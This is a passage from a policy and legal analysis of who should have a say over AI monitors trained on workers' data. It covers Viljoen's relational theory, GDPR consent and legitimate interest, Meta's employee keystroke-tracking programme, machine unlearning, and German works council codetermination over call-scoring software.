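The people who supply records differ from the people who face the results because companies use records about some people to draw conclusions about others. Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Yale Law Journal, 2021) builds a theory on this. She gives the example of an imaginary company, TattooView AI, whose software helps police recognise gang tattoos. Police use it to detain Ben because he has the same tattoo as Adam, whose picture was in the training data.

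In one version, the FBI photographed Adam's tattoo while he was in custody. A right to refuse would have protected both men, because Adam would have used it. In the other version, Adam is a former gang member who regrets his past. He posts the pictures on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos to help identify members. TattooView AI later buys the website. Adam agreed and approves of the result, but Ben is no better off.

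Viljoen calls the relation between a person and the company that collects her data vertical. The relation between Adam and Ben, who have the same tattoo, is horizontal, and it extends to everyone else with that tattoo. Privacy law deals mostly with vertical relations. Viljoen rejects the idea that the effect on Ben is a side effect like pollution, because a polluter would gladly get rid of its pollution, whereas a data company wants Adam's record for the predictions it permits about people like Ben.

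This is why asking each person for permission isn't enough. Suppose 200 agents supplied 1,000 calls each. If one refuses, the company can still train much the same scorer on the other 199,000 calls and use it on her. If many refuse, the effect may be worse than if nobody had, because agents with poor marks have the most reason to withhold their calls, and the scorer would then learn mainly from confident agents.

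Viljoen imagines two organisations that record all the water a household uses. Watercorp wants to sell what it learns to advertisers and insurers. Waterorg is the public water authority of a drought-prone town and wants to share water fairly. A rule that required consent or payment would treat the two alike. It would also let objectors disrupt Waterorg's plans, which would do the most harm to the poorest and driest districts. Viljoen thinks that Waterorg may collect data even from people who object, provided that residents are fully represented in deciding what it is used for. Watercorp's customers could be paid or allowed to leave and still have no say in how their data is used.

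An employer with a call scorer resembles Watercorp, but it could move somewhat closer to Waterorg by giving its staff a permanent say in the scorer's purpose and criteria. The analogy is imperfect because a town has elections and constitutional limits, and most companies have neither. Representation also doesn't guarantee fairness within the group. In another of Viljoen's examples, a woman installs a doorbell camera that shares footage with the police. It records her two neighbours, one white and one Black, and the Black neighbour faces a greater risk of violence as a result. Similarly, a majority of agents could approve a call scorer that works well enough for them but transcribes one accent inaccurately.

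### Objections and replies

An employer can object that it owns the recordings, just as it owns the reports its staff write, and that it has to check how staff treat its customers. Ownership weakens the contribution argument, and may reduce it to a question about pay, but it doesn't weaken the subjection argument. A company owns its warehouse too, and the people who work there can still have a claim to a say in setting their hours. The need for oversight justifies having a monitor, but it doesn't follow that the employer should choose the criteria alone.

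The company could also point out that it doesn't need any particular agent's calls, which is why one agent has so little bargaining power. Agents have more power as a group, but the company may be able to do without all of their calls by buying a supplier's model, training on invented conversations or using a written list of criteria. Agents would then lose any claim to a say that was based on supplying the data, but they could still claim one on the grounds that they are being judged.

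The objection that logged people would vote in their own interest is harder to answer. In the earlier threshold example, agents would probably vote for the high setting, which spares them hundreds of wrong flags, and customers would be harmed by the bad calls it misses. But the employer has as much reason to prefer a low setting. Bias on both sides is a reason to have them agree on the threshold openly, with the counts of wrong flags and missed calls in front of them, rather than leave the choice to either.

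People who know how a monitor works can also game it. A call-center agent who learns that the scorer rewards using the customer's name may use it six times a call. This is mostly a fault in the criteria, because a score that agents can raise without serving anyone better is measuring the wrong thing. Agents also can't follow rules they haven't seen. Disclosure is a bigger problem in fraud detection, where a pattern in payments may be excellent evidence until fraudsters learn that someone is looking for it. Employers can publish what counts as misconduct and show the detection methods only to a few representatives who are bound to secrecy, but the other workers then have to trust representatives who can't tell them everything.

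Customers, patients and the public also have a stake, sometimes a larger one than the staff. The all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision should help to make it, would include them, but González-Ricoy and Magaña argue that it would include far too many others. A company's prices affect its competitors, for example, who would then get a vote on them. González-Ricoy and Magaña accept that an outsider's complaint can be as serious as an employee's, or more so, but think regulation often deals with it better than a vote, and they allow for advisory committees. Giving more parties a vote also slows agreement and makes managers harder to hold to account, because they serve more aims at once. This suggests that monitors should be subject to legal minimum standards that an employer and its staff can't bargain away.

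The remaining objection is that participation is slow and often for show. Sloane and colleagues trace participatory design to Scandinavian workers who helped design their own workplace technology in the 1970s, and they think much of what now goes by that name is "participation-washing". Some cities, for example, require workshops with residents before they approve a building project, but the experts who run them may ignore what residents say. Success in one place also doesn't transfer to others. If a supplier consults the agents at its first client and then sells the scorer to fifty others, the agents at those fifty have had no say. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can form fair partnerships while they make money by extracting data and selling at scale.

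The criticism that participation can be used for show is serious when participation depends on a company's goodwill, which is mainly the case with consultation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) concludes that organisers must define participation as power. It uses Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder, which ranks public involvement from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and finds that many engagements go no further than informing or consulting. A body that can withhold its agreement is much harder to use for show, but it is also slower, which matters for software that changes every month. To reduce the delay, the body could agree the criteria once and reopen them only when an update changes the number of flags by more than a fixed amount.

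In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, partly because he thinks it rests on weak grounds. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply that eight common sceptical arguments are misconceptions. Their dispute is about AI in society at large, where it is unclear who should have a say. This is less of a problem in a workplace, which has a list of employees.

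### A fraud monitor and a nurses' monitor

If a bank trains a monitor on the messages of traders who committed fraud, the contribution argument gives the fraudsters a claim over the monitor, perhaps the strongest of anyone, which can't be right. Its defenders could say that wrongdoers forfeit their claim, but then the claim depends on what people deserve and no longer on whose records made the model. They could also say that honest traders have a claim too, because the monitor needs ordinary messages to learn to tell fraud apart from them. That is a fair point, but traders who join later would still have no claim.

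Honest traders who resemble fraudsters have the most at stake. Some of the fraudsters probably wrote "let's take this offline" before discussing something illegal, but people also write it when they are tired of typing. The monitor puts these honest traders in Ben's position. They have good grounds for helping to decide who sees a flag, what evidence a manager needs before acting on it, and how a trader can answer it. They have a much weaker claim to know the detection methods, and no claim to switch the monitor off. The fraudsters have useful knowledge, and the bank might do well to interview them, but that doesn't entitle them to a vote.

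Contribution looks like a much stronger reason for giving people a say when a hospital records its best nurses giving medicines and trains a safety monitor to flag departures from what they do. The standard is the nurses' own skill, and it would be shabby to take it without asking, or to sell the monitor to other hospitals without paying them. But even if they all gladly agree, their consent doesn't make it fair to flag a newly qualified nurse, on a night ward with half the staff, for skipping a second check that nobody was free to do.

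Both groups of nurses have information that the monitor lacks. The experts can explain that they sometimes change the order of their checks because a patient is frightened, and the night staff can explain what the ward is like at four in the morning. A hospital that asked only the experts would miss what the night staff know. But the nurses might also want fewer flags than is good for the patients, who may die if a check is missed. The nurses should therefore have a say in how the hospital responds to a missed check, and in whether a flag leads to discipline or to adding a nurse to the shift, but they should not be able to drop the second check for dangerous drugs.

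### How much say each argument supports

The contribution argument supports asking people for permission and paying them, but not giving them a say over the criteria. Under this argument, former staff and raters also have a claim that present staff can't exercise for them. The knowledge argument supports consulting people, as long as this happens early enough to change the labels and the criteria. It applies to the widest range of people, including customers and patients, but under it the company never has to do what they suggest.

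The subjection argument is the one that supports codetermination, both for current staff and for a standing body that can speak for future recruits. Its strength depends on how much weight one gives to the freedom to quit. Someone who thinks most agents can realistically quit will support only consultation. But if quitting is hard and the next employer uses the same software, consultation is not enough, because the agent has to work under the standard even if the company rejects her comments. Codetermination should then cover the criteria, the threshold and the consequences of a score, which directly govern her work. There is less reason to extend it to technical choices that barely affect her.

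Legitimacy also requires the company, even after it has settled all this, to give reasons for each serious decision and provide a reviewer who can overturn it. An employer could do both without codetermination, and a company that has reached agreement with its staff still owes both to any agent the scorer rates wrongly.

Consent thus serves the narrowest purpose of the four degrees of involvement, although it is the one companies most readily offer. Even that purpose is hard to serve at work, where the people asking for the agent's consent also pay her wages.

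## Individual consent, opting out and withdrawal

When an agent signs her employer's consent form, her consent is usually not valid under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets conditions for consent that employers can seldom meet. Most employers therefore rely on another legal ground, which doesn't require them to ask her.

### What makes consent valid

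An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data in the EU, and consent is one of them. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, quote the GDPR's standard for consent, a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of agreement, which a person must give through a clear act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. If the organisation has several purposes, the person must be able to agree to some and refuse others. They can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.

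Suppose the telecoms company tries to meet these conditions for its call scorer. Playing an agent's recordings to new staff, training the scorer on them and selling the scorer to other firms are separate purposes, so the consent form needs a separate question for each. The agent also has to understand what she is agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that anyone can understand this when the data goes into a generative AI system. In their example, a voice actor allows some recordings to be used for audiobooks, and the resulting model could later make the same voice endorse a politician. A call scorer is narrower, so the agent can foresee more of its uses, but she can't know whether the next version will also judge her tone.

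Most employers who rely on consent fail to meet the requirement that it be freely given. In its Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work, the Article 29 Working Party, a panel of the EU's national privacy regulators, wrote that employees are "almost never in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", because they depend on the employer. Consent is not free if an employee has good reason to fear that refusing will count against her at the next pay review, and she doesn't have to prove that her manager threatened her.

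The regulators allowed for rare exceptions, where refusing has no consequences. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, gives the example of a film crew that wants to shoot in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for consent, and anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming. The telecoms company could do something similar with some effort, for instance by having an outside firm collect the agents' answers and remove the refusers' calls before any manager saw the list. Refusing would then have no consequences for an agent, though the company would still use the scorer on her calls.

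Employers also can't ask for consent and then switch to another legal ground when people refuse, because the EDPB considers that unfair to people who believed they had a choice. This gives employers a reason never to ask. The rules protect an agent from a consent form she wouldn't dare to refuse, but in practice they also mean that employers use her data without asking her.

### Legitimate interest and the right to object

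Employers mostly use the ground of *legitimate interest* instead. It lets an organisation use personal data without permission if it passes three tests: it has a real and lawful interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The organisation makes this assessment itself and must be able to justify it to a regulator.

The telecoms company would easily pass the first test, since wanting good customer service is lawful. The second is harder to pass, because the company doesn't need real conversations if a scorer trained on invented ones would work about as well. The third depends partly on what the agents could have expected when they took the calls. Agents who once heard that the company recorded calls for "training purposes" would have expected a supervisor to play them to recruits, not the company to train a scorer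 on them.

Regulators sometimes reject an employer's reasoning. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, an analysis of workers' rights in Ireland, cites the French regulator's fine against Amazon for an "excessively intrusive" monitoring system, which followed complaints from unions in four other countries. One indicator in Amazon's French warehouses flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and the regulator decided legitimate interest did not cover it. Privacy law can therefore occasionally reach a single criterion in a productivity evaluator, but in this case the regulator removed it, years after Amazon had chosen it.

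An individual's own remedy is the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. The agent can object to the use of her data for reasons to do with her particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override hers. If she stammers and the software transcribes her badly, she could object both to the use of her old recordings in training and to the scoring of her new calls, though the second objection would help her more. The company decides first, and if it refused, she would have to go to the regulator or a court. If she won, she would be exempt, but the software would still score a colleague who stammers and prefers not to mention it in the same way as before.

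Consent and legitimate interest also lead to different results when people do nothing, as most do. If an agent never replies, their calls stay out of the dataset when the company needs consent and go in when it relies on legitimate interest.

RTÉ's analysis advises workers to first find out what data their employer holds on them. Employees in Ireland can request a copy of their data, and their representatives can ask for the impact assessment that an employer must write before risky processing. The analysis recommends coordinating these requests because most workers can't risk being the test case.

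The EU may soon make legitimate interest easier to use for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but governments were still negotiating the GDPR changes in late September. One of those changes is a new article that would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems. The Commission's proposal includes safeguards, such as a right to object without giving a reason.

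A draft from Ireland, which was chairing the governments' talks, then leaked. According to *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, the draft article (numbered 88bis) keeps the legal ground but removes several of the Commission's safeguards, including an exclusion for children and protections on transparency and the right to object. ETUCE is campaigning against the draft, so its account may not be neutral. If the account is right, people would lose the right to object without giving reasons. They would probably keep the ordinary right to object, because Article 21 covers everything an organisation does on the ground of legitimate interest.

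More broadly, ETUCE fears that a special article would create a presumption in favour of AI developers, putting anyone who objects at a disadvantage. This would affect teachers, among others, because school software records how they teach and communicate. Even if the governments agree among themselves, they still have to settle the final text with the European Parliament.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

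Employees in the United States have few of these rights, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tried to collect data from its US employees on a large scale without their consent. In April 2026 it began installing keystroke-tracking software on their work computers. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the purpose as teaching AI agents basic computer skills, such as using dropdown menus. A memo told employees that they could help just by doing their daily work. The resulting model would imitate employees rather than judge them, but using their data raises the same question of consent.

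Meta's employees couldn't opt out. heise's *After protests* mentions a "required consent" that some of them repeatedly ignored, while others found ways to disable the program in their device settings. Consent that an employer requires is not consent under the GDPR. Meta promised not to use the data to monitor staff or evaluate their performance. RTÉ's analysis notes that the company also announced 8,000 job cuts in the same week that news of the software broke. Employees very likely connected the cuts with agents that do office work.

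European staff were supposed to be unaffected by Meta's monitoring software. In early May, Carolan (2026) wrote in *Meta's worker surveillance tests EU rules on AI and labor* that EU privacy law does not permit such surveillance of them. On 29 May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that the software drew on more than 200 apps and websites, and that Meta had told staff it would capture any email or direct message sent to a US colleague, wherever the sender was. Messages from an employee in Dublin to a US colleague would therefore be in the dataset, even though she had no software on her own computer to switch off.

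Meta also told staff that it would "dissociate" the data from identifying information and so could not look up or delete any one person's records. This partly protects privacy, but it also makes withdrawal impossible. Employees wrote the messages to do their jobs, and Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that feeding them to an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish regulator that data about EU employees was not part of the tool's "primary purpose".

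One employee analysed the log files and concluded that the software also collected copied text, code changes and the times a computer went to sleep. She thought this was enough to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about the details, and her post disappeared.

In June Meta began letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes, after which it resumed automatically, and apply for a full exemption. heise lists the accepted reasons for exemption as sensitive work, limited bandwidth at home and limited access to power in the field. Simply not wanting to take part is not among them. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that Meta's memo on the changes gave no criteria for approval, and that a petition against the programme had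 more than 1,500 signatures by then. In the same memo, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*, Meta said it remained "confident in the privacy protections", which included allowing only a few engineers to see the raw data.

On 18 June Meta discovered that employees across the company could open the databases. Engineers applied a fix within four hours, but it did not work, and on 22 June one of them warned colleagues that the data was still exposed. Meta then suspended the programme. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company had no sign of improper access. The vice president in charge, Stephane Kasriel, said Meta had "gathered sufficient data to assess the long-term value of the tool".

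By 15 September 2026, when Business Standard published *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, the petition had passed 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended. Meta said that participation would be optional if the programme returned. No outlet appears to have reported a restart since. The petition probably won the pauses and the exemptions, but Meta suspended the programme only after the security failure. Making participation optional in future would not address the recordings from April to June. Meta has not explained what it did with them or whether any model was trained on them.

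Employees also had no way to check Meta's promise about performance reviews. In July, 26 employees whom Meta was laying off sued the company, claiming that it had chosen people partly by keystroke and activity-monitoring data and software-assisted rankings (CBS News, *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, 2026). People on medical or family leave allegedly fared worst because they couldn't accumulate activity scores while away. Meta says such decisions are "made by people" (Tilo, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, 2026). The employees' claims are unproven, and the reports don't connect the keystroke data with the AI training programme.

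### What people agree to when someone asks

Meta never found out how many employees would have consented. An experiment from the same summer gives some idea. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 61 full-time professionals in human resources, sales, marketing and management and gave each a simulated task from their own line of work. The HR staff, for example, had to handle a complaint about a manager from an employee who had asked them not to disclose it. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then explained it to two simulated coworkers.

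A language model turned all this into a list of reusable lessons, which the participants could correct. Song and colleagues then asked them to imagine a company repository and decide whether to release their material to it. A random half were told that human professionals would reuse the material, and the other half that AI systems would. In the human-reuse group, 30 of 31 people agreed to release it (96.8%), compared with 23 of 30 in the AI group (76.7%).

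The difference is statistically significant, but it comes down to seven refusals against one. With so few people, the true share who would agree to AI reuse could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. The setting was also artificial, since participants had no real employer present, so they could refuse without fear, and had no real job to lose by agreeing. They took part in June and July, when Meta's programme was in the news, which may have made some of them warier of AI.

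The most relevant result for call-centre scorers, which learn only from recorded conversations, is that participants were less willing to share conversations than other material. Among those who agreed to AI reuse, 65% released their chats with the simulated coworkers, while 87% released their finished work and 87% released their written reasoning. The gap was about as wide in the group that shared with people, so the reluctance has little to do with AI. One participant called conversations "more unpredictable and less controlled" than considered writing.

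Participants also rated how certain conditions would change their willingness, on a scale from 1 (much less willing) to 7 (much more willing), with 4 for no change. Being able to review, correct, restrict or withdraw the material averaged 6.03 in the AI group and 5.26 in the other. Credit for reuse averaged 6.07 and 4.97. Several people in the AI group wanted control to continue after they had agreed, for example through a notification whenever someone used their contribution. Others wanted anonymity, which is hard to combine with continued control because a company can't notify contributors or remove their material if it no longer knows which material is theirs.

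Both groups also said they would be more willing if the company promised not to use their material to evaluate or replace them. An individual can make her consent conditional on such a promise, but to be useful, the promise has to cover her colleagues too, and she can't negotiate for them.

### Chatbots and coding assistants

Chatbot users can at least close their accounts, and companies usually let them opt out of training. In 2025, people with personal ChatGPT accounts could stop OpenAI from training on their new chats by turning off a setting named "Improve the model for everyone". That autumn, Anthropic asked people with personal accounts to decide whether it could train on their chats and Claude Code sessions. The pop-up window had the switch already set to yes. Those who left it on also allowed the company to keep their data for five years instead of the usual 30 days. A setting that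 is on by default is an opt-out and would not count as consent under the GDPR.

Under their 2025 terms, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trained on business customers' data by default, and the employer, as the customer, chose whether to share it. An engineer who uses a coding assistant at work therefore can't make that choice herself. Her sessions are probably safer from the supplier than they would be on a personal account, but they are no safer from her employer, which can often export the logs and could use them to build a monitor or a productivity evaluator.

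Under the privacy policy that Anthropic introduced in September 2025, the company can use some conversations to get better at detecting harmful content, even when the user has opted out of training. These are conversations that its systems flag for safety review or that users report. OpenAI had a similar rule for feedback, under which rating an answer could allow the company to use the whole conversation for training.

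The safety exception is easy to defend. People who want a chatbot's help with fraud would be the first to opt out, and a monitor trained only on willing users' conversations would have too few examples of what it has to catch. But many flags are wrong. If they were as unreliable as those of the call monitor at its middle threshold, nearly three in four flagged conversations would be innocent. Training on these conversations helps if a person has reviewed them and marked them as false alarms, since the monitor learns to leave similar users alone. When nobody reviews a conversation and the flag itself becomes the label, the monitor learns to repeat its mistake. Users who have opted out have good reason to ask which of these happens, and they can't find out from the opt-out switch.

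### What withdrawal does to a trained model

Someone who consented can later withdraw, and the company must then delete her data if it has no other legal ground for keeping it. Anything the company did with the data while it had consent, including training, remains lawful. If the agent withdraws consent for her calls a month after the telecoms company finished its scorer, the company deletes the recordings but keeps using the scorer.

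Pistilli and Trevelin see a basic mismatch between consent and AI, because the influence of someone's data stays in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They add that a firm deploying a model often has no access to the data someone else trained it on, so it can't trace the people concerned or ask for their consent again.

Fully removing a person's data from a model means deleting the data and retraining from scratch. For a large language model this can take months and cost many millions of dollars, and no company will do it for one person. A call scorer is small enough to retrain overnight, but the result would probably disappoint the agent who withdrew. With only one of 200 agents gone, the new scorer would give nearly the same marks as the old one, including on her own calls. Only a large group that withdrew together could expect to change the marks much.

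Retraining a model also doesn't change other models already trained on its outputs. If a rater withdraws her judgements and the AI company retrains its reward model without them, the chatbot trained on the old reward model's scores stays the same. To remove her influence completely, the company would also have to retrain the chatbot and any other model trained on the chatbot's answers.

*Machine unlearning* methods remove the influence of particular data from a model without full retraining. The most reliable kind requires planning before training starts. The telecoms company could divide its 200 agents into 20 groups of ten, train a small model on each group's calls, and average the 20 scores. When an agent withdraws, the company retrains only her group's model without her calls, which removes her influence entirely and takes a twentieth of the work of full retraining. The saving shrinks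 as more people withdraw. If ten agents chosen at random withdrew, the company would have to retrain about eight of the 20 models on average. Each small model also sees only a twentieth of the calls, so the combined scorer is usually less accurate than one trained on everything.

Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. One is to train it in the opposite direction on the material it should forget, while continuing normal training on the rest. This takes little compute, but it is hard to verify that it has worked. Researchers have recovered supposedly erased material from language models with a little further training, or just by storing the model's parameters at lower precision. Unlearning is awkward to test in a scorer because retraining it without the agent's calls would barely change its behavior, so a scorer that had successfully unlearned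 them would behave almost exactly like the original.

Regulators can also make a company delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face recognition on customers' pictures after misleading them about its use. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had developed from the photos, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2023 the FTC reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a monitoring system that compared shoppers on camera with pictures of suspected shoplifters and falsely flagged thousands of people. The FTC banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the pictures and the algorithms it had developed from them. Deletion stops a model's standard from being applied to anyone, which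 an individual withdrawal can't do. But it depends on a regulator finding that the company broke the law, and it doesn't let the people concerned propose a better standard.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that a trained model can contain personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or obtaining that data by questioning it, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case. If a company trained its model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, order it to delete part of the dataset or, where a lesser measure would not be enough, order it to delete the whole dataset or the model.

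If the model is anonymous, though, the GDPR no longer applies to it, and the Board concluded that this holds even when the training was unlawful. A scorer that outputs only a number is much less likely than a chatbot to reveal its training data, so the company might well establish that its scorer is anonymous. The agents whose calls trained it would then have no claim on the model under privacy law. They could still object each time it scored one of their calls, because each new recording is personal data.

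The Board also recommended measures that companies can take before training, such as leaving a reasonable period between collecting the data and using it, and offering everyone an unconditional opt-out from the start. For the call scorer, the company might announce the plan, publish the intended uses and wait three months. An agent who opted out in that time would keep her calls out of the model, so the company wouldn't need to make the model unlearn them.

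## How German works councils decide on monitoring software

German employers usually can't use software that scores call-centre agents' calls until the works council agrees, so agents may have a say in it even if they never individually signed or refused anything. Under the Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*), employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Its members are employees who do council work in paid time. The Act forbids them to strike against the employer, so their influence comes almost entirely from the rights it gives them.

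### Information and an outside expert

Section 90 requires the telecoms company, like other employers, to tell the council about planned uses of AI early enough for its objections to change the plan, and then to discuss those uses with it. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a checklist for employers from the law firm Covington, says the employer must inform the council before finalising its decisions. The company may still reject everything the council suggests. If the company presents the scorer only after signing a contract, the council can enforce its right to information in the labour court, but by then the supplier may have chosen the labels and trained the model.

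Section 80 entitles the council to the documents it needs for its work. For the call scorer, these could include the scoring criteria, the supplier's contract and the counts of right and wrong flags. If the company never counted the wrong flags, it has little to hand over about accuracy, and the council would have to negotiate for a test.

Few councils can judge an error rate on their own. They may bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense, but normally have to show that they need one. Since 2021 the Act has presumed this need whenever a council has to assess AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert, the scope of the work and the fee, and a reluctant employer can delay the agreement.

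Council members and their experts must not disclose business secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential, so a bank could show them its fraud monitor's detection methods.

### Devices that are able to monitor

Section 87 lists the matters on which the employer needs the council's agreement. Number 6 covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the English translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice. Since the 1970s, the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, has asked whether a device is able to monitor staff. A literal reading would let a company avoid needing agreement by declaring that its software had another purpose. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the court's test departs from the wording of the Act. The law firm network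 Ius Laboris explains that the test is justified by the need to protect employees' personal rights.

In one case, a company gave its shop staff headsets for talking to each other. According to SHRM, an American association for HR professionals, nobody could trace the use of a headset to an individual employee, but the Federal Labour Court still treated the system as subject to codetermination. The works council that had asked for a ban on the headsets represented only one branch, however. Because the system ran across several sites, the court ruled that the right belonged to the central works council, which is made up of delegates from the local councils. The same would apply to call-scoring software that head office runs for ten call centres. Agents who know that the billing system at their site keeps freezing would have to convince a delegate that this matters, and the delegate would have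 to convince the other nine sites.

A monitor that checks an AI coding agent can also monitor the engineer whose instructions appear in the agent's logs. An employer in Germany would probably need its works council's agreement to run one, even if nobody intended to monitor the engineer. The same is probably true of software like Meta's keystroke recorder, whatever the company promised about performance reviews.

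For the council to have a say over software as a monitoring tool, the employer must be able to access the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. OpenAI might have stored what they typed, but the company couldn't see it and so wasn't monitoring anyone. Section 87 also gives the council a say on general conduct in the workplace, but the court found that the company's chatbot guidelines concerned how people did their work, which an employer may decide alone. If the company had bought business accounts whose logs an administrator could read, the council would have had a much better case.

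### Criteria under section 94(2)

Codetermination over the device lets the council negotiate what the scorer records, who sees the results and what the company may do with them. The criteria for a good call fall more clearly under section 94(2), which requires the council's agreement to general assessment principles. That section covers any uniform rules for judging performance, including a paper form, so the supervisors' old forms needed the council's agreement even before anyone considered training a model on them.

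Section 94(2) matters most when a general language model applies a written list of criteria. If a German firm scored calls on 50 aspects, as Co-op Legal Services reportedly does, its council could review each one and refuse to let "mentions a further product" count for more than "lets the customer finish speaking". If the firm instead trained a model on scored calls, the council would have to negotiate over which calls and whose scores to use, and then test what the model had learned.

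If scores affect bonuses, the council can also insist on a say in the bonus rules under numbers 10 and 11 of section 87, unless a collective agreement with a union already settles them. If the software selects people for redundancy, section 95 requires the council's agreement to the selection guidelines.

These rights are mainly defensive. Noerr, following the Federal Labour Court, describes number 6 as a right of defence, which gives the council a say in how the employer monitors but doesn't let it demand a device the employer doesn't want. Section 94(2) likewise lets the council reject assessment criteria but not force the employer to adopt any. The council therefore can't make an employer introduce software to score calls, even for an agent who would prefer it to a supervisor who has favourites.

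### When the two sides disagree

Either side can take a dispute over section 87 or section 94(2) to the conciliation board. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on a neutral chair. If they can't agree on one, the labour court appoints the chair. The chair doesn't take part in the first vote, which often ends in a tie. If it does, the board discusses the matter again and holds a second vote that includes the chair, so the chair's idea of a fair compromise tends to prevail. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, and either side has two weeks to challenge it in court on the ground that the board exceeded its discretion.

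The council can delay a call scorer until negotiations and the conciliation board's proceedings end, but it has no permanent veto. The board can impose the scorer over the council's objections, with whatever conditions a majority supports. The employer pays the board's costs, including the chair's fee, which gives it another reason to settle early.

According to Covington, if an employer introduces a monitoring tool without the works council's agreement, the council can ask the labour court for an injunction to block the launch or suspend the tool's use until the two sides have completed the co-determination procedure. A court may also decide that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the system. The telecoms company could have to switch off a scorer that its bonus scheme already depends on.

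An employee can't give up her rights under a works agreement unless the council agrees. A manager therefore can't get a new recruit to sign a form accepting more monitoring than her colleagues do. Either side can usually end the agreement with three months' notice, but on codetermined matters its terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them.

Individual agents also have some rights of their own. An agent can ask for an explanation of how the company calculates her pay, discuss her assessment, and bring a council member along. She can also complain of unfair treatment. If the employer and the council disagree about her complaint, the council can take it to the conciliation board, unless she is claiming a legal entitlement. The council must put a proposal on its agenda within two months if 5% of the workforce support it, which means three people at a call centre with fifty employees.

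### Legal limits on what the two sides can agree

In 2017 the Federal Labour Court overturned a conciliation board's award that allowed an insurance company to continuously record the main steps of each claims handler's work with software. The company wanted to compare how much work its claims handlers were getting through, with the stated purpose of understanding and balancing workloads. The court held that permanently recording nearly everything a person does at work puts them under constant pressure and seriously violates their personality rights. It found that the company's interest did not justify this and that the board's award could not make it lawful.

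This ruling is a serious problem for the call scorer, whose main selling point is that it scores every call. Talking to customers is most of an agent's job, so scores for all of her calls, reported under her name, look a lot like the insurer's statistics. An employer could argue that one score per call reveals less than a record of each working step, but that argument is weaker for a system that scores 50 aspects of every call.

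In December 2024 the Hesse Regional Labour Court held that a works council can't enforce codetermination over data protection as such, because privacy law already settles the matter. The two sides may still agree on stricter rules voluntarily. In the case, a conciliation board had imposed an agreement covering a company's planned personnel management system. The council objected that the agreement lacked proper data protection rules, especially for processing employees' data in the United States. Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025) adds that the agreement did regulate when the employer could use log data to monitor staff, and warns that other regional courts may not follow the ruling.

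The ruling separates rules that an agent would think of as one subject. A council can insist that supervisors don't rank agents by their calls, because that concerns monitoring. But it apparently can't insist that the company delete the calls after 90 days, even though deletion would also stop supervisors from using them to rank agents. *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025), by another law firm, GÖRG, lists what agreements on IT systems typically cover: the system and its purposes, access rights, connections to other systems, and any monitoring of conduct or performance. According to GÖRG, a council can't insist on data protection rules or bans on using evidence in court.

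The EU Court of Justice limited voluntary agreements too. In case C-65/23, decided the same month, an employer had tested the HR software Workday with real employee data and sent its American parent company more of the data than a works agreement allowed. The court ruled that works agreements must meet the basic requirements of the GDPR, including that the processing is necessary, and that judges may fully review whether they do. The Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee €200. The ruling means that a council can't make the call scorer lawful just by agreeing to it. An agent whose accent the software mishears keeps her rights under privacy and discrimination law, even if most of her colleagues accept the software.

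### An agreement on the call scorer

If the telecoms company and its council want an agreement that would survive in court, they could consult *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, an annotated model agreement on AI that Ranft and Wannöffel (2026) developed with three companies. It has sections on assessing a system's effects in advance, piloting it, protecting employees from performance monitoring, and securing their pay. Ranft and Wannöffel think nobody can fully understand how a complex AI model produces its results, so they favour involving the council throughout the process over having it inspect the algorithm.

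The table adapts this approach to the call scorer. The clauses are invented, and the last column gives a cautious reading of the law.

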